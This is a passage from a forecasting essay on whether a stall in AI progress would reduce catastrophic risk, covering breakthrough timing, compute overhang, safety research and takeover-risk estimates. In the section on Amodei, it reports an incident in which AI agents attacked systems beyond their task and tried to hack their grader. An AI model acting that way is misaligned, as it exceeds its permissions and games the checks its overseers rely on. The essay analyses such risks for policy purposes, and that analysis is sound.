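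Open-weight models can already carry out some attacks on software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, the model that Barry found six to seven months behind, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Three months is a short time, though, and people don't always know when someone has broken into their accounts.

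Extra time helps defenders less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction program may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. This extra time can also end early, since a group that obtains published or stolen weights does not have to wait for training to become affordable.

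## How a new method could end a stall suddenly

Copying and cheaper chips help more developers reach the existing frontier, but they don't advance it. If language models stop improving while developers still have plenty of compute, AI won't get much further until someone finds a different method. In his May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that finding one might not take long.

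### Alexander's estimate of the wait

Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the Transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He then asks how far back AGI would branch off from this line of work. Most sceptics choose a fairly recent point. By his account, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. So reaching AGI may take one more advance as big as the Transformer, or perhaps one as big as deep learning.

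To estimate how long that would take, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Here he applies it to the period without a comparable advance. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates this with a geyser. A visitor would need extraordinary luck to see it erupt within the hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but would probably see an eruption in that time if the last one was ten minutes ago.

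If the last advance came a years ago, the rule is

P(wait longer than t) = a ÷ (a + t)

One way to derive it comes from Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. Suppose that advances arrive at a constant rate of λ per year, but nobody knows λ. A prior that does not depend on the unit of time has to be proportional to 1/λ. The evidence is one advance followed by a years without another, which has a likelihood proportional to λe^(−aλ). Multiplying the two and rescaling gives a probability density of ae^(−aλ) for λ. At a given rate, the chance of t more empty years is e^(−tλ), and averaging this over all possible rates gives

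∫ ae^(−aλ) × e^(−tλ) dλ = a ÷ (a + t), with the integral running from 0 to infinity

The formula equals one half at t = a, so the median wait is a. The chance that the advance has come is 25% at t = a/3, where the formula equals three quarters, and 75% at t = 3a.

| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | Chance of waiting over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
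| Transformer, 9 years ago | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 15% |
| Modern deep learning, 16 years ago | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 24% |

Alexander stresses the 25% column because three to five years is about how long people who expect language models to suffice think AGI will take. The last column deserves as much attention, because the rule has such a long tail that the average wait is infinite. The chance of an advance like the Transformer starts at about 11% a year and halves after nine years without one. This decline is slow enough that the advance is certain to come eventually, though it could take a lifetime.

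### Testing the rule

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Caves (2000) attacked an equivalent rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had proposed for things as different as the Berlin Wall and the human species. Caves showed that the rule is valid only for someone who knows of no time scale relevant to the thing being predicted. For example, it gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. Alexander offers the rule only as a default for people who distrust detailed models of AI, and admits that he doesn't know what its probability distribution would mean for AI. But we do know roughly how many people do research and what they have tried, and some of that evidence points to a longer wait. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their formula is a poor guide when there is good reason to expect success to take a long time.

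The median wait also depends on how Lindy's law is defined. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines it as the average remaining lifetime being proportional to the present age. If the average remaining wait equals the age, the formula becomes (a ÷ (a + t))², and the median wait for a new Transformer falls from nine years to under four.

Which past advances to count is an even larger uncertainty. If there were S advances over the T years since the first of them, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of no further advance within t years at (T ÷ (T + t))^S. The table applies this formula to different selections from Alexander's list.

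| Advances counted | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 8 months | 2 years |
| Deep learning and the Transformer | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| Networks with several layers, deep learning and the Transformer | 6 years | 15 years |
| Networks with several layers alone | 20 years | 59 years |

The median ranges from two to 59 years, so the answer depends mostly on how big an advance one thinks is missing. Someone who thinks AI took a wrong turn in the 1960s can use Alexander's rule and still expect to wait decades.

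Alexander's list also suffers from survivorship bias. He compiled it by looking back from a technology that works, so it contains only the ideas that led there. Nobody would draw up such a list for a field whose next advance never came. He gives an example of such a field in his post on sigmoids. The airspeed record climbed through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the last reached its limit, but it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976 because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

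Dangerous AI might also need more than one advance. If advances keep arriving at the same unknown rate, the chance of getting at least k of them within t years is (t ÷ (a + t))^k. With a = 9, the chance of getting two advances as big as the Transformer, one after the other, within five years is (5 ÷ 14)², or 13%, compared with 36% for one. The median wait for two is 22 years. This is more than twice the nine-year median for one, because a long wait for the first advance is evidence that the rate is low, so the second will probably be slow as well. For three advances, the median is 35 years and the chance of waiting more than fifty is 39%. If researchers could look for two advances at the same time, with each search as fast as a single one, the median would be 16 years.

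Alexander considers whether later advances are harder to find because researchers have already found the easy ones. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant, and that AI has gained them at an unprecedented rate and will soon have AI's help. He therefore regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. The shrinking gaps in his list seem to support this, but recent advances look bigger now than they will in fifty years, and a list compiled in 1990 would have included many that he leaves out. His reply also depends on researchers staying through the stall. If a stall in language models drove away investors and halved the effective search, the median wait for a new Transformer would double to 18 years.

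### Methods already on the shelf

The missing method may already exist in some form. Alexander argues that developers have little reason to risk money on alternatives while more compute still improves language models. He expects that if that stopped, there would be a few months of confusion while the leading developers tried the proposals they already have "lying around", and then progress would resume where it left off.

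Neural networks existed for decades before deep learning made them the leading method, which supports the idea that the method that ends a stall may already have been proposed. They don't support the claim that this could happen within a few months, because nobody could tell in 1980 that neural networks were the right method to pursue. Developers today can test many more ideas at once, which should shorten the search if an existing proposal works with little change. It would help less if success needed several changes together, since each would look useless when tested alone.

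Byrnes expects the next method to resemble the human brain, and he describes many candidates that don't yet work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he notes that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex learns, and that the simulations based on them are unimpressive toys. He guesses that the new method will take "probably 5 to 25 years", which is close to Alexander's range, though Byrnes reached it from his own view of the research.

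### Chips that are waiting for a method

A new method may spread through the industry much faster than the Transformer did. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander points out that developers spent most of that time scaling up. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, mostly during 2022, 500,000 times as much as the Transformer's inventors had used in their experiments. A leading developer that found a comparable method now would already have enough chips to scale it up by that much.

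A compute overhang is computing power already in place that a new method could use at once. It can grow during a stall. If budgets stay frozen and price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, a method found after three years could use 2.7 times as much compute as developers had when the stall began, and one found after nine years could use 21 times as much. A longer stall may therefore end in a steeper rise in AI capabilities, but whether delay is harmful on balance also depends on how people use the extra years.

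The overhang disappears if developers stop replacing their chips. Suppose they cut spending on chips by four fifths, chips last five years and price-performance improves only 1.2-fold a year. After five years they would have half as much compute as before the cut, and they would not get back to the original amount until about nine years after the cut.

The chips needed to train a new method may also be busy running existing models. If language models stop improving but remain useful, customers will keep paying to run them, and a developer that uses those chips for training instead gives up that income. This would slow an unproven method more than a proven one, since a developer with convincing early results could outbid most other users for chips.

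The new method might not suit the chips. If it needed many small steps in strict order, it might run at 1% of a specialised AI chip's normal speed, which would cancel nearly fourteen years of accumulation at 1.4-fold a year.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objects more generally that programmers have quickly used up whatever each new generation of hardware made possible. Even a clever engineer is unlikely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari console. This is a good reason to think today's chips have limits that no software could overcome. It is a weaker reason to doubt an overhang in AI, because game programmers knew what they were trying to build, while AI researchers in this kind of stall would not yet have the idea they need.

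### Whether other technologies caught up after a pause

Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, then a pause, then a rapid return to the trend (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts, 2023). He looked for pauses with an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, during which the technology's main input kept improving. He found no good example.

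The closest case is the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry elsewhere. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose very fast for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Few people were spending money on fast cars, so the engines may have gone unused for longer than they would have in a more valuable field.

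In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a reader proposed American warships as an example, because they multiplied after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed. Heninger found that some of the tonnage figures were wrong by a factor of ten, and another reader pointed out that the United States built the ships because it was at war. A fairer criticism from the discussion was that imposed pauses are rare in any technology, so a lack of overhangs after them is weak evidence.

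Two of Heninger's other cases fit a technical stall better. Progress in optical fibre, measured by how much data a cable carries and how far, paused between the third and fourth generations and then caught up with the old trend. Most new generations had needed one significant change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it came later and brought a bigger jump. Particle accelerators also slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up with the next. Heninger sets both cases aside because the pauses came from the technology itself, but a stall caused by the limits of language models would too. The cases show that a new method can make up for lost time, but not that stored-up inputs caused the surge, since the new designs may explain all of it.

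His study also gives a reason to expect a smaller overhang in AI. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the engines kept improving without them. Progress in AI chips, however, depends partly on how much AI developers spend.

### If the new method needs little compute

Byrnes thinks the overhang is already large enough for a new method to produce human-level AI. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ times a second and allowed one operation for each. On that basis, he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming computer of 2023 could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person. By 2025 he expected that developers could also train such an AI with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's compute is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which ten H100s running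 at 40% of their peak speed could perform in about two months, for less than $40,000 in rent at October's price.

That figure is a guess about an algorithm nobody has found. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* estimates that a human brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty years of learning, which is 5 to 500 times that guess. Even the top of that range is half the compute used to train GPT-4. If either estimate is roughly right, the leading developers have had enough compute since 2022 to use a method that learns as efficiently as a brain.

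He also expects the new method to go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. Language models quickly became useful by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so he thinks most of the research comes before it can do anything impressive, and little remains between that point and superintelligence. The stall would then end with almost no warning.

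A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this, arguing that researchers will probably have a crude version of the method before an efficient one, and will combine it with language models and run it on enormous clusters. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have used far more compute to train a system that automates much of AI research. The commenter also estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, needed 30 to 300 times as much compute to become far better than any human at Go as it needed to match a skilled player. The history of deep learning supports the commenter's argument, since early systems were inefficient and improved over years of refinement.

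The effect of a crash in chip spending depends on how much computing power a new method needs. If its first version needs an enormous cluster, the world would first have to rebuild any data centres it had let run down, which could add years and give plenty of warning. If Byrnes is right, the graphics cards in ordinary gaming computers would be enough.

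## Whether the time gained lowers the risk

Most people who want to slow AI down reject premise 6, that AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. But they disagree about how much time would help, and some of their reasons apply only to a planned slowdown.

### How much time is enough

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them to prevent disasters was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models far more useful to study. He believes that if developers gained even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities and spent it on alignment research, they could greatly reduce the risk.

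One of his examples is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt. Researchers could not have studied such behaviour in 2023, because no model was capable of it. If AI had stalled in December 2026, they would have had models like these and plenty of time to study them in detail.

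In November, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models. He thinks the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. They want many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so they conclude that an international agreement is probably necessary. In the project's scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that development should take "maybe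 a decade or so" instead of a single year.

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports Lifland's estimates for this plan and its alternatives, assuming that each begins in early 2029.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance that misaligned AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
| Leading developer spends some of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
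| Domestic regulation and export controls | about 1.5 years | 55% |
| Sabotage of China's programme | 2–3 years | 50% |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% |

The plans that take longer carry less risk, but they also differ in other ways. The first two are only about five weeks apart, yet their risk differs by 15 percentage points, so nearly all of that reduction must come from the extra effort on safety. Between the second plan and the last, the risk halves with about every four and a half years added. That rate probably overstates the effect of time, because only the last plan includes international inspections and public research. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures.

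Greenblatt (2025) gave a similar range in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, before he became an author of *AI 2040*. He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with ten years for safety work and 75% with almost no effort. His figures imply that the risk halves about every three years, but again the plans differ in effort as well as time.

A delay of a few weeks or months lowers the risk only slightly on any of these estimates. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) multiplied Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period by six generations of models and got 84 days. He thinks the company should stop altogether. Even if each year of delay halved the risk, 84 days would lower a 20% risk only to 17%.

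### Safety research during a stall

Researchers may not be able to use the extra time well until AI is more capable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects only moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because researchers have to work on theory and on weaker systems. Once it exists, they can experiment on it directly and use it in their research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. He advises reaching AGI quickly and pausing before deploying it widely. On this account, a stall before AGI adds years to the period when safety research is less productive.

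Work on weak models can still be useful for stronger ones. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two behaviours looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to make ChatGPT helpful and polite. The approach also made language models much easier to sell, so it may have brought dangerous AI closer.

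The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has worked on alignment since the 2000s without solving it, for most of that time with few staff and no capable AI to experiment on. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the institute's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. The experience of a handful of theorists can't show what a large field could do in the same time, but it suggests that years alone achieve little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at the institute, want a ban with no time limit. According to Bostrom, they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help with the eventual transition.

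The AI Futures Project would leave most of the research to AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that developers would pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, keep it in heavily guarded data centres and have billions of copies work on alignment. He expects the copies to do tens of billions of researcher-years of work, whereas a thousand human researchers would do 20,000 in a twenty-year stall. If alignment takes anything like tens of billions of researcher-years, no stall at today's level of AI could last long enough.

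A stall could also reduce funding for safety research. Developers pay for much of it, and in the middle case of the earlier example, OpenAI's research budget fell by 73% when investors left. If safety kept its share of that budget and progress were proportional to spending, twenty years of stall would produce as much progress as 5.4 years at the old budget. Safety's share could shrink if struggling companies considered it optional. A stall that left budgets intact would be much more useful, because the same researchers could study one generation of models thoroughly instead of starting again every few months.

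### Time that nobody planned for

Some kinds of preparation don't depend on AI companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because people and organisations adopt it slowly, and that this gives everyone time to adapt. A stall would give them more time, in which courts, for example, could settle who is liable when an AI causes harm. Such adaptation works best against harms that show up in ordinary use, and would help less against a system that escaped its developer's control before anyone outside the company had used it.

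A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled Narayanan and Kapoor's view that preparing for superintelligence requires quite different measures from preparing for AI as a normal technology. The reader largely accepted that preparing for superintelligence is safer, but asked how the AI Futures Project would adapt if progress turned out slower than expected. During a stall, most governments would probably prepare for the AI that already existed rather than for superintelligence.

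In the planned slowdown described in *AI 2040*, the United States and China declare where their chips are, admit each other's inspectors and pause new training runs. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. Dozens of companies then catch up with the leaders under supervision. In an unplanned stall, lagging companies would also catch up, but nobody would be inspecting them.

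A stall in computing power could even push researchers who can't get more chips to concentrate on algorithms, which is the shift the AI Futures Project wants to avoid. Hamamoto explains that the project's plan favours progress through bigger training runs over better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

Governments could still use an unplanned stall to negotiate, which might be easier while neither side expected to win soon. But they would feel less urgency, because a stall would bring few alarming advances. In Alexander's account, the American government seeks a deal only after a series of such advances convinces it that AI is getting out of control.

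### Reasons the risk might rise

Who builds dangerous AI first may matter more than when. As an invented example, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful leading developer builds it first and 30% if anyone else does. If the leader has an even chance of being first, the overall risk is 20%. If a long stall lets rivals catch up and cuts the leader's chance to one in five, the overall risk rises to 26%. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the leader uses up its lead taking extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. A developer that lost its lead during a stall could no longer pause in this way.

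The public might also stop listening to warnings about AI. Bostrom lists ways a deliberate pause could backfire, and two of them apply to a stall. If people pause too early and decide it was pointless, they will be less willing to pause when it matters. If experts warn of a danger and no catastrophe follows, people will take their next warning less seriously. After a stall, forecasts of superintelligence by 2030 would look foolish, even if the forecasters had been right about the danger. Politicians could then be slow to react if a new method suddenly restarted progress and a compute overhang sped it up.

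Even supporters of a long slowdown think the risk would eventually start rising again. Alexander mainly worries that the agreement would collapse. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they lapsed in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of the world's AI chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a government secretly training military AI on those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make secret projects easier. Alexander concludes that governments should finish what they want to do within a decade or two.

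### One year compared with twenty

The table shows how delays of one and twenty years would change a risk on arrival that starts at 20%. The rates are assumptions. The first is one reading of Amodei's claim that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and the second comes from Lifland's estimates. The third applies the 73% budget cut to the second, and the last uses the example of the careful leader. The risk never falls below 2%.

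| View | How the risk on arrival changes | After one year | After twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast safety progress | Halves every year | 10% | 2% |
| Slower safety progress | Halves every 4.5 years | 17% | 2% |
| Slower progress with 73% less research | Halves every 17 years | 19% | 9% |
| No progress (premise 6) | Stays the same | 20% | 20% |
| Rivals overtake a careful leader | Rises steadily | 20.3% | 26% |

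Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much one year of delay lowers the risk, but on these assumptions a twenty-year delay would lower it to the same level for both. In a long stall, their disagreement matters much less than whether anyone keeps funding the research and whether careful developers stay ahead.

If all five views are equally plausible, a twenty-year delay cuts the expected risk from 20% to about 12%. But the first two views assume well-funded research throughout. An unplanned stall that began with a financial crash would fit the other three better, and under those the risk after twenty years averages 18%. Premise 6 is therefore a poor assumption about a planned slowdown, but it could be close to true for a stall like this.

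### The cost of waiting

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would have done. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years left. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would therefore give people more years on average as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

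Usually there is also the choice of launching later. Let p be the risk that a launch kills everyone and r the rate at which that risk is falling. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, 1/40 and 1/1,400. Waiting another year lowers the risk by about p × r. But a fraction m₀ of people die during that year, and 1 − p of them would have survived the launch. Against this, everyone else lives through an ordinary year, which is worth a fraction m₁ of a 1,400-year life. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

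p × r = m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Under the formula, if a 20% risk halves every year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to 3.4%, which takes 2.6 years. If it halves every four and a half years, the threshold is 13.6%, which takes 2.5 years to reach. If it halves only every 17 years, as in the example with less research, the threshold is about 36%. The 20% risk is already below that, so waiting would lose more years of life than it saved.

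The fast and slower rates of safety progress thus lead to almost the same wait. The AI Futures Project's longer delay makes sense mainly because the project assumes a much higher initial risk. If that risk is 75%, Lifland's estimate for a race, and halves every four and a half years, Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about eleven years, close to the ten years in *AI 2040*. The comparison is rough because Lifland estimated the chance of a takeover, which many people might survive.

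After those eleven years, the launch would still have a 13.6% chance of killing everyone. Launching is still the best choice under the formula because it gives no weight to future generations. Bostrom leaves the case where they do count for later work, but he argued in 2003 that very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. People who care less about the distant future of their own lives would also wait longer, because they would value centuries of extra life less. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, when an 80% risk falls by 1% a year, discounting future years at 3% raises the best wait from 14 years to 76.

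A planned slowdown might give up fewer of AI's benefits than a stall. In *AI 2040* the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and AI matches the best human experts by 2035, so people could have many new medicines while they waited for superintelligence. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's economic model and are very speculative. During a stall, companies could keep adopting the AI they already had, but any cure that needed better AI would have to wait.

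At the 0.1% a year assumed earlier, other dangers would also add about two percentage points of risk over a twenty-year delay. That would double the 2% risk left after twenty years of well-funded safety research.

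## Technical stalls that could last for decades

A delay of twenty years could lower the risk considerably. A technical stall could last for decades if dangerous AI needs far more compute than developers have and compute has become slow to accumulate. It would last forever if nobody can build dangerous AI at all.

### Nesov's calculation

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, estimated how long such a delay would last in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He compared the largest training systems of successive years and projected the trend.

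| Year | Frontier training system | Speed relative to 2022 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips | 1 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 14 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 160 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 (projected) | not specified | 2,000 | $140 billion |

A 160-fold increase in compute over four years is about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper compute accounts for roughly 1.4-fold of that, and higher spending for the rest. If spending kept rising at the same pace, a system would cost $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks nobody could pay that unless AI had already crossed important capability thresholds.

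Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take 22 years. Nesov estimates 20 to 25 years.

He also expects the later compute to be less useful, because text will run out. Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more text to make the best use of it. By his estimate, a very sparse model trained on the 2028 system would need 1,400 trillion tokens to do so. Developers might repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but in experiments repeated text was nearly as good as new text for only about five rounds.

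Reinforcement learning might not make up for this. Nesov cites a study in which models with reasoning training solved more problems than the original models when each had only a few attempts per problem. The original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. This suggested that the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. The large gains from reasoning models since then make such a limit look less likely, at least at the level Nesov feared.

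Readers on LessWrong disputed the size of the slowdown. One expected chip production to keep growing, which would raise compute growth to about 1.56-fold a year and shorten the 22 years to 17. Another suggested Nvidia's profit margins would collapse. Someone calculated in reply that even a 60% saving on the whole system would bring the date forward by less than three years.

One commenter guessed that if companies froze their compute and hiring, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its speed. In the research equation, that corresponds to a b of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which means that ideas get harder to find fairly slowly.

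### His assumptions against spending in 2026

Spending is still rising. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to invest $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, another 60% increase.

Other forecasts point to slower growth. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together forecast up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Analysts expect the same four to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, about 40% more, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The 金融界 article also reports that lenders are demanding more compensation for risk, and that Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

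The leading developers could keep increasing their compute for a while after total spending slows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. From then on, quadrupling their compute each year would require the world to more than double its spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

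Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop, partly because flat spending still adds new chips to those already running. By a rough calculation, the added chips give a one-time gain of about 1.8-fold over Nesov's figures. With growth of 1.4-fold a year, that gain brings later dates forward by less than two years.

Nesov's projected 2026 system would match about 1.1 million H100s. The largest known data centre now matches 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so construction is slightly ahead of his projection. But his 2028 system would match 15 million, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach only 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer would have to link several sites of that size to keep up with his projection.

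Training runs have also been getting longer, which Nesov leaves out. Epoch AI found that their duration grew about 1.4-fold a year. Runs of more than about nine months are seldom worthwhile, and on current trends the longest will reach that limit around 2027. Longer runs will then stop adding to compute growth, even if funding continues. Epoch estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year overall, and dividing that by 1.4 gives almost exactly Nesov's 3.55.

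His arithmetic therefore holds up well. Whether spending will level off by 2029 is still open.

### Adding algorithms to the calculation

Nesov counts only compute, but algorithms would keep improving too. Suppose that dangerous AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the frontier has now. A leading developer's compute has recently grown about 4.1-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of annual algorithmic improvement, ranging from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold, so 3.5-fold is a reasonable middle figure. Combined, the two rates increase effective compute about 14-fold a year, so developers would close the gap in three and a half years.

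Suppose that spending goes flat and hardware improves 1.4-fold a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, it falls to about 1.35-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 1.9-fold a year, and closing the same gap takes about 14.5 years.

Hardware may also reach a physical limit. If that limit is a further 200-fold improvement, hardware would reach it in about 16 years. Algorithms would have improved about 110-fold by then, for a total gain of roughly 20,000-fold. If the gap is larger than that, researchers would have to close the rest with a fixed amount of compute.

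This is an illustration, not a forecast. Its largest simplification is that algorithmic progress slows immediately, whereas in the research equation the slowdown is gradual and takes longer when b is lower. The last two columns of the table include this gradual slowdown. In all the flat-spending columns, hardware stops improving after a 200-fold gain.

| Effective compute still needed | Recent growth continues | Flat spending, immediate slowdown | Flat spending, gradual slowdown (b = 0.25) | Flat spending, gradual slowdown (b = 1) |
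|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.7 years | 7 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.6 years | 11 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 10,000 times | 3.5 years | 14.5 years | 9 years | 12 years |
| 100,000 times | 4.3 years | 22 years or more | 12 years | 16 years |
| 1 million times | 5.2 years | 37 years or more | 15 years | 49 years |
| 100 million times | 6.9 years | 112 years or more | 32 years | about 3,600 years |

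With a gap of 10,000 or less, flat spending delays dangerous AI by less than twenty years in every column. If the gap is a million, the delay may or may not reach twenty years, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Only the largest gap gives a delay of several decades in every column.

Slower hardware progress would have a larger effect. If price-performance improved only 1.2-fold a year, as it might after a crash, a 10,000-fold gap would take 27 years to close with an immediate slowdown and 12 to 21 years with a gradual one. If compute did not grow at all, closing the gap with better algorithms alone would take at least 29 years, and thousands of years if b is 1. A technical stall is therefore most likely to last for decades if budgets stay flat and hardware barely improves.

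The example also leaves out research done by AI, which could speed up progress and shorten every delay in the table. The delays could shrink much more if that speedup became self-sustaining.

The hardware limit is also uncertain, because the 200-fold figure measures energy efficiency, while the 1.4-fold growth rate measures price. Using the earlier rough ceiling of a 1,700-fold gain in calculation per dollar, effective compute would grow more than a millionfold before hardware stopped improving.

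Developers can also close part of a gap by letting a model work longer on each problem. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives an example in which using 100 times as much compute to run a model replaces a tenfold increase in training compute. That would shorten the 14.5 years to 11. Running a model this way would cost too much for everyday work, but someone planning an attack might need the result only once. The substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude, so it can't close a millionfold gap.

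### How large the gap might be

The 10,000-fold figure comes from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train AI that could do all of the world's cognitive work than AI that could readily do 20% of it, weighted by economic value. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times was plausible. He believes AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity.

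Today's AI may not have reached Davidson's starting point, the ability to do 20% of cognitive work. He valued that work at about $10 trillion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1% of that at a yearly rate. Revenue understates what AI could do, because many companies have yet to adopt it and customers pay less than the work is worth. Still, if today's AI falls short of the 20% mark, it has further to go to reach full automation than Davidson's gap. Dangerous misuse could be much closer, since helping someone make a biological weapon doesn't require AI that can do every job.

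Judging by past models, a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute adds about 60 points on Epoch's capabilities index, or seven to eight times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so the example assumes that dangerous AI is a little over four years away at the recent pace.

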